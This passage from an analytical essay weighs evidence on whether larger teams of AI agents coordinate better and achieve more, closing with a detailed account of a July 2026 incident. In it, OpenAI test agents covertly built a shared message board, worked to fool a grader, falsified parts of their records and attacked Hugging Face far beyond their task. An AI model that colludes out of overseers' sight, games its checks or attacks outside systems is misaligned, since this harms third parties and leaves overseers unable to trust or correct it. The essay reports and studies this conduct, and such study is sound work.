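Groups of four agreed on the right country about as often as groups of 16, but were less accurate because they also often agreed on a wrong one. No group of 128 agreed on a wrong country, but more than half of their games ended in a split, usually between the right country and a plausible rival. Correct agreement fell from about 50% to 40%, which could be chance with only about 40 games at each size. The drop in wrong agreement to zero and the rise in splits are too large to be chance.

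Pavlova and Tanaka explain the pattern by which fragments the group happens to receive. Some agents have a fragment that clearly points to the right country, and others have one that seems to point just as clearly to the rival. Both kinds mostly stick to their answer, while agents with ambiguous fragments copy what they hear. If a proportion a of all fragments is of a certain kind, the probability that nobody in a group of N has one is

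(1 − a)ᴺ

Suppose 20% of fragments clearly favour the right country and 5% favour the rival. In a group of four, there is a 41% chance that no agent has good evidence for the right country. The agents may then copy each other until they settle on a country by chance. Tanaka (2026) calls this process memetic drift in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*. In a group of 16, the chance that no agent has good evidence for the right country falls to 3%, but there is still a 44% chance that none has evidence for the rival. With 128 agents, there are almost certainly some with evidence for each country, and both sides keep winning over some of the undecided agents.

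The explanation fits the rise in splits well but the peak in accuracy less well. Pavlova and Tanaka acknowledge that the mix of evidence alone doesn't produce a peak in their model. They get one by averaging the model over the evidence measured in each game, but it comes at 32 agents instead of 16. They also chose some of the model's settings because those settings matched the general trend.

Another test showed that well-informed agents have less influence in larger groups. The researchers gave one in eight agents in each group a fragment that clearly identified the flag. After ten rounds, this had raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points in groups of eight but only about 17 in groups of 128.

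The number 16 comes from one model, one kind of puzzle and one way of passing messages, and the paper warns against applying its findings to deployed swarms. The results are therefore too narrow to show that AI teams work best within an "optimal operating range", as NTT Research (2026) claims in its announcement. Pavlova and Tanaka also argue that a split can be safer than a false consensus, because some agents still have the right answer and could correct the rest.

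### Whether faster messages would have helped

None of these studies varied the speed of the channel, so none tests premise (3) directly. But slow communication was rarely the reason groups failed to agree. In the letter experiment, every agent saw a complete and current list before each choice. Delivering the list faster would have shortened each run but not raised the majority force, which set the critical size. The naming game also suggests that speed was not the main limit, since even very large groups formed a convention while each agent remembered only five meetings.

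A richer channel might help in the flag game, where each agent sees a fragment of a picture but passes on only a country and one sentence. If 64 agents could send their fragments to one agent, it would see most of the flag and wouldn't need to weigh rival opinions. Pavlova and Tanaka didn't test this, but the flag game is the kind of task where premise (3) looks most promising, because the group already has the information and loses it in short messages.

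How agents use messages can matter as much as what the messages contain. In a version of the game where eight agents saw everyone's current guess, the researchers changed only the instruction about how much weight to give the others. Accuracy ranged from 54% with the least weight to 81% with the most. When agents talked in pairs, the group was most accurate when each agent gave others somewhat more weight than its own fragment, and giving them even more weight reduced accuracy. Anyone who builds a large team therefore has to choose the weight to suit the task and channel.

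The critical sizes also apply only to groups without a leader, because a leader could settle the choice of letter with a single announcement. An organised team of AI agents could reach agreement above its model's critical size. But settling on a letter is much easier than building something together, so agreement among 1,000 agents is little evidence that 1,000 agents can do useful work together.

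## What larger teams of AI agents achieve

Premise (4) is that larger coordinated groups achieve more. This can mean that a team gets a result sooner than one worker would, as when ten people clear a field, or that it gets a result one worker never could, as when four people lift a piano.

Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, expect teams of AI agents to do some work faster than a single agent could, and some work that a single agent could not do at all. They compare a team to a construction crew, which costs more in total than a single builder but has the same two advantages. A competitor with fewer agents can catch up by waiting if a large team only saves time, but not if the result is out of reach for a small team.

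### The same result sooner

The parallelisation exponent, λ, summarises how much time a team saves. If one worker has a speed of 1, N workers have a speed of

N^λ

A team of N finishes in 1 / N^λ of the time one worker would need. Because all N work throughout, the job uses N / N^λ = N^(1−λ) times as much labour as one worker would. The table gives the results for 10,000 agents.

| λ | Speed compared with one agent | Total labour compared with one agent | Efficiency of each agent |
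|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 100 times | 1% |
| 0.6 | 251 times | 40 times | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 631 times | 16 times | 6.3% |
| 1 | 10,000 times | the same | 100% |

With λ = 0.6, the agents do in an hour what would take one agent more than ten days, but 97.5% of their effort does not speed up the work.

Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it falls when workers get in each other's way. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He considers this range very close to economists' estimates for human teams.

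If Ord's estimate is right, it counts against premise (3), that faster channels let larger groups coordinate. Agents exchange messages far faster than people, so if slow messages caused most of the waste in human teams, AI teams should waste much less and have a higher λ. On this estimate, their λ is no higher. It could still rise, as Understanding AI points out, because companies are getting better at training agents to work together.

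Applying a λ from small teams to large ones is also risky. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, a tenth of the job has to happen in sequence. Ten agents are 5.3 times as fast as one, which gives a λ of 0.72. But going from 100 agents to 1,000 raises the speedup only from 9.2 to 9.9, so λ over that range is about 0.03. Anyone who had measured only the small team would expect 1,000 agents to be about 145 times as fast as one.

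In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, larger teams of agents mainly saved time. According to Understanding AI's account of the system card, the document Anthropic published with the model, the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents scored far higher than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer.

Ilin and Richtárik got a smaller speedup on a task where agents can interfere with each other's work. Each agent planned routes for several robots on a shared floor, where different agents' robots could collide. On the larger version of the task, six agents completed the search about twice as fast as one agent planning for every robot, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.39.

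The agents' knowledge of each other's robots mattered more than the number of agents. On a smaller version of the task, three agents found collision-free plans in every run when the software gave them the collisions that a checking program had found. Without this information, the same team rarely avoided collisions. A better rule for combining the agents' proposals also cut the six-agent team's search time by about 30%, and neither improvement needed a faster communication channel.

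### One large team or many small ones

Someone with 100 agents can let them all work alone and keep the best result, put them all in one team, or do something in between. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 12 tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, writing proofs that a computer can check, and exploiting a known flaw in a browser. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Each agent had 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. Agents in a team shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

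Ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average across all 12. The gap was widest on tasks where single agents rarely made much progress. In one task, agents had to translate a difficult mathematical proof into a form that a computer could check. The best of the 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100, and the best of the ten teams scored 55.

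The researchers tried one large team on only four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. The large team's score fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and on two of them the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

Wang and colleagues blame copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team make progress, but it can pull a large one towards a single approach. The agents in the letter experiment, which followed the majority, would have the same problem if they had to search for something new. James Evans gave the same reason for funding many disconnected research projects.

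The fall from 64 to 100 agents is based on only one to five runs at each size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest posts and those an agent hadn't read, which made useful older posts harder to find. This can't fully explain the fall because the index worked the same way at both sizes, although it would hide more posts in the larger team.

A formula accounts for much of the pattern. If B agents form teams of k, there are B/k teams, and the best of them should score about

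μ + σ√(2 ln(B/k))

Here μ is the average score of one team and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between teams. Keeping only the best of several attempts benefits from luck. The benefit grows when scores vary more and when there are more attempts, but each extra attempt adds less than the one before. Agents working separately make the most attempts but have a low average score. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so B/k = 1, the logarithm is zero, and the expected score is μ.

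Take a task in which agents had to classify the points in a network. A single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.51 standard deviations above the average and the best of ten about 1.54. (The square root gives 3.03 and 2.15, because it is accurate only for much larger numbers.) The expected results are therefore

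- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1

This calculation predicts an advantage of 13% for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. It correctly predicted whether the teams would win for nine of the 12 tasks. It did badly where scores were far from a bell curve, for example because many attempts failed outright.

The same study shows that the size of the gain depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks the model already did well alone, but still helped clearly on tasks that were hard for it.

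### Managers and the division of work

Human organisations use managers to avoid having everyone talk to everyone, and Wang and colleagues tested whether a manager also helps a team of agents. They replaced the forum with one agent that assigned the work and collected reports. The other agents had no direct contact with each other. On all three tasks they report, these managed teams scored lower than teams with a forum, and lower than the same number of agents working alone. On one task, the best of ten managed teams reached 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it.

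A lead agent did help in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026). For each of 200 programs, agents received the documentation and a copy they could run but not read, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. The lead agent in each team gave jobs to workers and combined their results. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than one agent alone but cost three to seven times as much.

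The teams produced better work than the single agent but took between 1.4 and 3.8 times as long. In the slowest version, the lead waited whenever a worker was busy. In the fastest, the lead carried on with its own work, but it often acted on partial results or finished the task before its workers had reported, which lowered the score by about 6 points. Explicit instructions to collect every report removed this loss, but the team then took about three times as long as the single agent.

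Workers were most useful as planners. When they only explored how the original program behaved, and the lead wrote and tested the new code, the team scored as high as one that also delegated coding and testing, at half the cost. Adding planners kept raising the score as the team grew, but adding coders or testers stopped helping after about four workers. More coders split the program into more files that the lead had to fit together, and more testers found little new.

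This makes premise (4) more precise. Exploring a program is easy to divide among agents, because ten agents can try ten different inputs without affecting each other, and their findings can be short. Writing code is harder to divide, because each part has to work with the rest, though this varies with the task. In a second set of tasks, the agents received the file layout and outlines of the functions, so the planning was already done, and extra coders helped most.

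The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons and involve different kinds of work. Samway and colleagues mainly compare a single agent with a team that has a lead, while Wang and colleagues compare such a team with ten agents that share findings freely. When the aim is to raise a score, every agent can submit a complete solution, so nobody has to assemble the parts, but a program with dozens of files needs someone to make sure they fit together.

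### Results that single agents didn't reach

Anthropic's smaller teams caught up when they had more time, but in some experiments sharing information seems to have achieved more than extra time or repeated attempts would. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules, goal and controls for themselves. Each game has six to ten levels. The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes a game alone. They had no assigned roles and shared a log of findings, failures and scores.

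Teams of five AI agents finished a game in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 games. Five agents working separately did so in 2.2% of runs, counting a run as a success if any of the five finished. It would take 33 separate agents to match a team of five, and 13 to match a team of three. In one game, all 64 solo attempts failed, but teams of five finished in 65% of runs.

A single agent may still be able to finish that game, since 64 failed attempts don't rule out a low success rate. If a solo agent had a true success rate of 4.5%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 64 attempts. At that rate, 23 separate agents would do as well as the team of five. Needing five agents instead of 23 would be an impressive reduction, but it wouldn't show that the team did something a single agent can't.

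The second concerns the benchmark's limit on how many actions an agent may take at each level. Each agent in the team had its own allowance, so a team of five could try five times as many moves as a solo agent and pool what it learned. Park and colleagues compared the team with several separate agents that each had a normal allowance, not with one agent that had all five allowances. The result shows that separate agents waste much of what they learn, but not how well one agent could do with the larger budget.

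The gap between the team and separate agents is smaller when measured by computation. A team of five wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, because its members wrote to each other and some kept working for longer. Separate agents would still have needed several times more computation to match the team's results. When each agent was limited to about 400,000 tokens, the separate agents did better, because the team hadn't yet made up for the time it spent on coordination.

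Park and colleagues think sharing helps most when agents can check whether an idea is an improvement, as they can when it lets them finish a level. On a collection of computer tasks where such feedback was less reliable, two agents working together did no better than two working separately. Their explanation also fits the flag game, where agents couldn't test their guesses and large groups often split.

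A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents set a record on a problem with a clear measure of success, which was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, the best team's program took up 1,957 bytes. The best human solution the researchers knew of took up 2,461 bytes, and the best from agents working separately took up 3,160 bytes.

In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), up to 48 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 studied unusual states of matter in which electrons act together as if they carried a fraction of an electron's charge. These states might be useful for quantum computers, but they usually survive only at extremely low temperatures because the energy needed to disturb them, called the gap, is small. The copies searched for theoretical models with a larger gap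 and shared their results on a message board. A program accepted a model only if it passed several numerical tests.

The agents worked from two starting models. On the first, the best team made the gap 10.8 times as large, while six agents each working alone made it between 1.1 and 3.2 times as large. On the second, the best team reached 16.3 times. Three of the six solo agents found nothing that passed the tests on this model, and the other three reached 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5 times.

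The members of one 18-agent team combined their findings. Two agents had tried adjusting one group of terms in the equations, gained less than 1%, and moved on. Another agent later worked out that only a third of those terms could help. By keeping only these, it raised the team's best result from 1.69 to 2.38 times the original gap. A different agent then combined useful terms that six agents had found and, after further tuning, reached 10.56 times.

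Each team member used fewer tokens than a solo agent, but the teams had up to 48 members, so the comparison with six solo agents doesn't hold total effort constant. On the second model, a few dozen more solo attempts might have come close to the team. This seems less likely on the first, where all six solo results were far below the team's. Zhang and colleagues also note that the 18 agents tried 38 different strategies in two hours, while two solo agents tried six. That is about two strategies for each team member and three for each solo agent, so the higher total isn't evidence that working together made the agents more inventive. The stronger evidence is that 45% of the team's proposals, but less than 1% of the solo agents', changed two kinds of term at once, which turned out to be necessary.

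These are calculations about small model systems, and nobody has yet made a material with the larger gap. The study is still valuable evidence about teams because the problem had no known answer.

Wang and colleagues provide limited evidence on whether a single agent would match a team if given more time. On the network task, a lone agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours cost the same as one agent working for 12, and scored 5.4 points more than a lone agent did in six hours. A single agent may get stuck, in which case a second agent with a different idea would help more than extra time. The researchers tested this on only one task, with a small model.

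### The Navier–Stokes run

In the most famous example of a large team, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, describes an 88-hour run with about 10,000 agents working at the same time.

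OpenAI's announcement doesn't settle whether the proof is correct. Under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a suitable publication and then withstand two years of scrutiny before it can win the prize, so this one can't be formally accepted before September 2028. Until mathematicians outside the company confirm the proof, it is safer to call it a claim. If it has a serious gap, the run is weak evidence of what large teams can achieve.

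Even if the proof is right, the number of agents may not have made the difference. Noam Brown, who works on this kind of system at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview quoted by Understanding AI, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He gave most of the credit to the unreleased model the agents ran on. He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried it because such runs are so expensive.

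Brown has spent years getting AI systems to work together, so he had no obvious reason to understate the team's contribution, although he did have a reason to praise his employer's model. His remark makes sense if the team mainly saved time. The run used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work by one agent. But if λ is 0.6, most of that effort was duplicated or wasted. A single agent would have needed about two and a half years, and a thousand agents about 15 days instead of the actual four. Ord's full range for λ puts the single-agent time between one and six years. Nobody has measured λ for this model or on this problem, however, and the calculation assumes that one agent could have found the proof at all.

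Percentages of credit for the model and the team don't mean much if a weaker model would have failed with any number of agents and the new model would have failed alone. In that case both were necessary, just as a rectangle's area depends on both its length and its width.

OpenAI's later results give Brown's view some support. In October 2026, the company released solutions to many open mathematical problems, including 90 from a list of 500 leading ones. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #189*, gives the average budget as three hours of "Pro-level compute" per question. That is hard to convert into agent-hours, and the problems may have been easier than Navier–Stokes, but it looks like far less than 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. The puzzle games are further evidence that a better model can make a team unnecessary. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily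 on the benchmark that their teams mostly failed.

### Would more AI researchers speed up research?

The largest disagreement about returns to more agents concerns AI research. If AI systems can improve AI, and each improvement lets a company run more of them, progress might accelerate, which some researchers call an intelligence explosion. Whether this happens depends partly on how much extra research the extra agents produce.

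Naam thinks larger teams of AI agents will achieve little on the hardest problems. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but holds that their ability to solve harder ones grows logarithmically at best. At that rate, each tenfold increase in agents, whether from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, adds the same number of points to a score. In some experiments, he sees gains shrink even faster or stop.

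Others assume much stronger returns. By Naam's account, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which is a λ of 1. He also reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software at a given level improve about 2.6 times as fast. This corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4, roughly twice the top of Ord's range. In these models, improvements also become harder to find, so the number of AI researchers has to grow faster than the difficulty does.

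To see why the shape of the returns matters, suppose each doubling of AI efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling takes 20% more research than the last.

- With λ = 1, research goes twice as fast and the next doubling takes 1.2 / 2 = 60% as long as the last one.
- With λ = 0.6, research goes 1.52 times as fast and the next doubling takes 79% as long.
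- With logarithmic returns, research speed might rise from 10 to 11 and then to 12. That is 10% and then 9%, less than the extra 20% of research required, so every doubling takes longer than the one before.

Progress in this example accelerates for any λ above 0.26, so Ord's diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but Naam's would. If the next doubling took 60% more research instead of 20%, λ would have to exceed 0.68, which is near the top of Ord's range. The debate depends on λ and how fast the difficulty grows. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam uses the data he has on returns and his own assumptions to estimate that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

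The two sides also rely on different measurements. Naam's evidence on teams comes from experiments in which researchers keep the model the same, add agents and record the score. He compares results at the scale of 100 agents and extrapolates to a billion. Wang and colleagues' formula is consistent with his extrapolation. For teams of ten, increasing the number of agents ten-million-fold, from 100 to a billion, raises the expected best result from about 1.5 standard deviations above the average to about 5.7. The benefit from extra attempts therefore grows less than fourfold.

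That formula applies when everyone starts from the same place and only the best result counts. Research usually accumulates, because one group's discovery becomes everyone's starting point. Zhang and colleagues' agents got from 1.3 to 10.56 this way, and an experiment that stops after 12 hours and discards all results but one misses most of this accumulation. Scores are also an imperfect measure. If each question on a test takes ten times as much work as the last, ten times as many agents will always earn only one more mark, even if they divide the work perfectly, so the returns look logarithmic because of the test's design.

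Models of an intelligence explosion make assumptions about how research labour affects progress. Economists usually estimate this relationship from history, by comparing how much effort went into a field with how fast it advanced. This captures how discoveries build on each other, which the experiments on agent teams mostly miss. But the effort came from people with different training and ideas, while a million copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. Past research teams also added computers and laboratories as they added people. Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. That would be an exponent of only about 0.1, although tokens aren't the same as agents, and a chip shortage may have limited the number of experiments.

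Copies may share weaknesses in judgement as well. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and didn't abandon approaches that weren't working. More copies would help if one of them occasionally judged correctly and the rest recognised it, but not if they all had the same poor judgement.

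λ may also change over time. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts should consider how quickly technology improves people's ability to use a lot of research effort at once, as well as how quickly it supplies the effort. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, still expects automated research to produce an explosion of technology, but thinks the usual evidence leaves its timing uncertain. Better channels between agents would be one such improvement, so this is where premise (3) could matter most.

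An experiment could decide much of this. Researchers would use one model and one problem with a clear measure of success and no ceiling, such as reducing the computation needed to train a small AI system to a given standard. They would run teams of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, along with the same numbers of agents divided into small separate teams. They could then estimate λ from the time each team takes to reach a given score. To test whether large teams can do what small ones never will, they would have to run the small teams until those had used as many agent-hours as the largest.

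The experiment would then have to run for several rounds, with every team building on its own best result, because the explosion models assume this and existing tests leave it out. Naam would be wrong about the kind of diminishing returns if each doubling of the team multiplied the rate of improvement by the same factor in every round. If each doubling only added a fixed amount to the rate, the models would need much weaker assumptions. Researchers would also need to run the experiment both with a fixed supply of chips for experiments and with a supply that grows with the team, to separate a shortage of ideas from a shortage of hardware.

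The largest teams would be the most expensive part, but they are also the hardest to leave out, because with up to about ten agents, a job whose speedup can never exceed tenfold looks much like one with a λ of 0.7.

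## A case of unplanned coordination: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which agents would work together and gave them a way to communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found their own way to communicate, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning each agent wrote down as it worked. Some agents had falsified parts of these records. The investigators had AI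 agents do most of the reading, so many of the figures are estimates.

### From one message to 1,200 agents

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel, each supposedly alone. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow what the test required. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

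One agent with an impossible task realised it could leave notes in software that all the agents used. It posted a request for ideas there, which started the message board. The table gives times in UTC.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | The first agent posts its request |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours later | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
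| 9 July, morning | A second agent takes over the first one's work and starts assigning tasks |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 in all |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents; about 1,200 have used the board, posting over 70,000 messages and files |

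Within hours the agents had worked out the correct flags without using the intended flaws. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check how they got each flag. This gave them a common problem, and they looked for a general way to fool the grader. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to find out how the grader worked.

### How a division of labour formed

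On the first evening, agents mostly asked each other questions. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder and much more computing budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. Within about two hours, the new agent had divided one problem between itself and two other agents and asked them not to duplicate each other's work. It later organised several projects involving hundreds of agents.

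The successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents could be from about 17% to 48%.

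No single agent was in charge of the whole group. The newsletter Pathways AI contrasts this with the more common design in which one lead agent directs the rest. It argues that leaders emerged almost entirely because of the information they came across and shared. The successor's large budget probably helped too, because it let the successor keep working after many other agents had used up theirs.

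The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a particular file or job. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate tested its own copy, checked how long agents had waited in an earlier case, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

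Other conventions, such as personal mailboxes, spread more slowly. By the evening of 9 July, the board's main list was 14 megabytes long, or about 3.5 million tokens at four characters per token, more than three times a million-token context window. One agent set up a personal mailbox to avoid the list, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. The first clear case investigators found of an agent copying a mailbox it had seen came roughly eight hours after that. By 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.

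The agents made large changes of plan more in response to news than to orders. On 11 July, after one agent reported a way to get data out of Hugging Face, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the grader, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have acted on the news without waiting for an order, as the officers listening to the corps radio did in 1991.

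### Taking risks for the group

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it normally can't find out how the grader works. A group can get round this if one agent submits its answer and arranges for the others to receive information afterwards. Some agents ran such experiments even though a mistake could make them fail their own task. Others tried to recruit agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. It seems to have given in after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

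Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, described such behaviour as "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. This resembles Bostrom's copy clan, whose members all want the same thing. But many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag without using the intended flaw and expected the grader to fail them for it.

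Agents with more to lose could be less willing to run these experiments. The agent that first proposed one of them cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit. So these agents didn't fully share a goal, even though about 95% of those in the attack were instances of the same model.

The agents still cooperated more than Olson's theory of self-interested groups would predict. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents leaving the general work to others and pursuing only their own tasks. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly, and most shared what they found without asking for anything in return.

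### Where the coordination failed

The successor itself complained about duplicated work. Some agents ignored the rules or followed them only in form. One announced a risky step but gave other agents only about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause them.

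Errors spread through the group as well. The agents' virtual machines sometimes reset, and several agents claimed to have found a pattern in the timing. One persuaded others to speed up their plans before a predicted wave of resets, which never came. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unintended action. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message, but at least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

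The rush to attack Hugging Face may also have been a mistake, even judged by the agents' own aims. Many had only a vague hope of finding something useful there. One noted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like the copying that Wang and colleagues blamed for the poor results of their largest teams.

By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader. The shutdown on 12 July may have stopped them, because it removed all the main coordinators of the attack. But the agents didn't need to fool the grader, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out in the first few hours. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist, and OpenAI reports that this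 did not improve their scores.

The board helped spread this misunderstanding. The founder told its successor that the grader was strict, and the successor organised large projects around that belief. The agents' agreement was weak evidence that the belief was true, because they were mostly copies of one model and relied on the same paper.

### Was the volume unusual, or the speed?

The 1,200 agents wrote 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. Over the 121 hours from the first message to the end of 13 July, they averaged about 580 an hour, or 14,000 a day. If office workers each send 20 emails a day, 1,200 of them send 24,000, which is more than the agents averaged. The agents were busier at times. In the first three hours, the 53 agents that had posted averaged 22 messages each, or at least one every eight minutes.

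The messages were also short. If they averaged 150 characters, at 1 bit per character, the whole group exchanged about 24 bits a second, roughly what one person can take in by listening. The true figure is probably higher because the agents wrote in shorthand, and this estimate leaves out file contents. Even so, the group didn't need much bandwidth for its discussions. It also sent only about one message for every ten possible pairs of agents, since one post could reach everyone.

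Roughly half the messages that the investigators could classify shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5% began with a coordination term such as HOLD, PLAN or CLAIM. That figure understates the amount of coordination, because some agents put assignments in replies, but most messages seem to have been about the work itself.

The speed at which the agents organised was more unusual. About 11 hours after the first message, one agent was dividing up technical work among others, and by 10 July most messages concerned three broad approaches that it had assigned agents to explore. People can organise quickly when everyone can see what the job requires, as when neighbours fill sandbags before a flood. Here, hundreds of agents that had never been in contact divided up research on a problem none of them had solved.

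The agents' similarity probably explains much of this speed. The founder's first message was a few abbreviations and the words "seek idea", yet other agents quickly understood how to use the board. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents could follow such messages because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. They shared a background, like the lifeboat crew that needed only one word from its captain.

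This makes the incident weak evidence for premise (3), that faster channels let larger groups coordinate. The channel was crude. Agents had to split their files into pieces, so about 5,900 files took up more than a million entries on the board, or around 180 per file. The agents didn't exchange internal states or merge their weights. The incident is better evidence that similar agents can form a large group over a poor channel, at least when they face the same obstacle.

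### Where the ability came from

Nobody planned this group, but OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents. In June 2025, Noam Brown compared AI systems to cavemen because they worked alone. Drawing on his later podcast interviews, Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together.

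Brown said this was very difficult to train, because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and messages from other agents interrupted them. He attributed the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, but did not say what else changed. His account shows that OpenAI trained models to coordinate, but not which part of the training made it work.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. In rare cases, agents without messaging tools found other ways to communicate. An agent would leave a note in a shared system, usually as a reminder to itself, and other agents that found it would realise they could write there too. Serious cases became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack.

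That model had also trained while an earlier message board existed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent left a note on 12 May asking for a missing file, and other agents began finding such notes the next day. OpenAI removed the software that held this board on 5 July, after heavy use had made it crash. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board. Deleting the old messages did not undo what the model had learned, so the agents may have organised quickly partly because the model had, in effect, practised during training.

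A separate case suggests that this behaviour didn't depend on ExploitGym. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public wikis, mostly on a little-used German-language one, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents pooled answers to a timed web-search task. The investigators could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning, but they think these agents were separate from the Hugging Face group. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

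### How much the coordination achieved

David Rein, a METR staff member who didn't work on the investigation, called the group a "complex mini-society of AIs", according to Mother Jones. An essay in Breakthrough Journal is more sceptical. Its two writers, who say they have no expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a poorly secured environment with the usual safeguards switched off.

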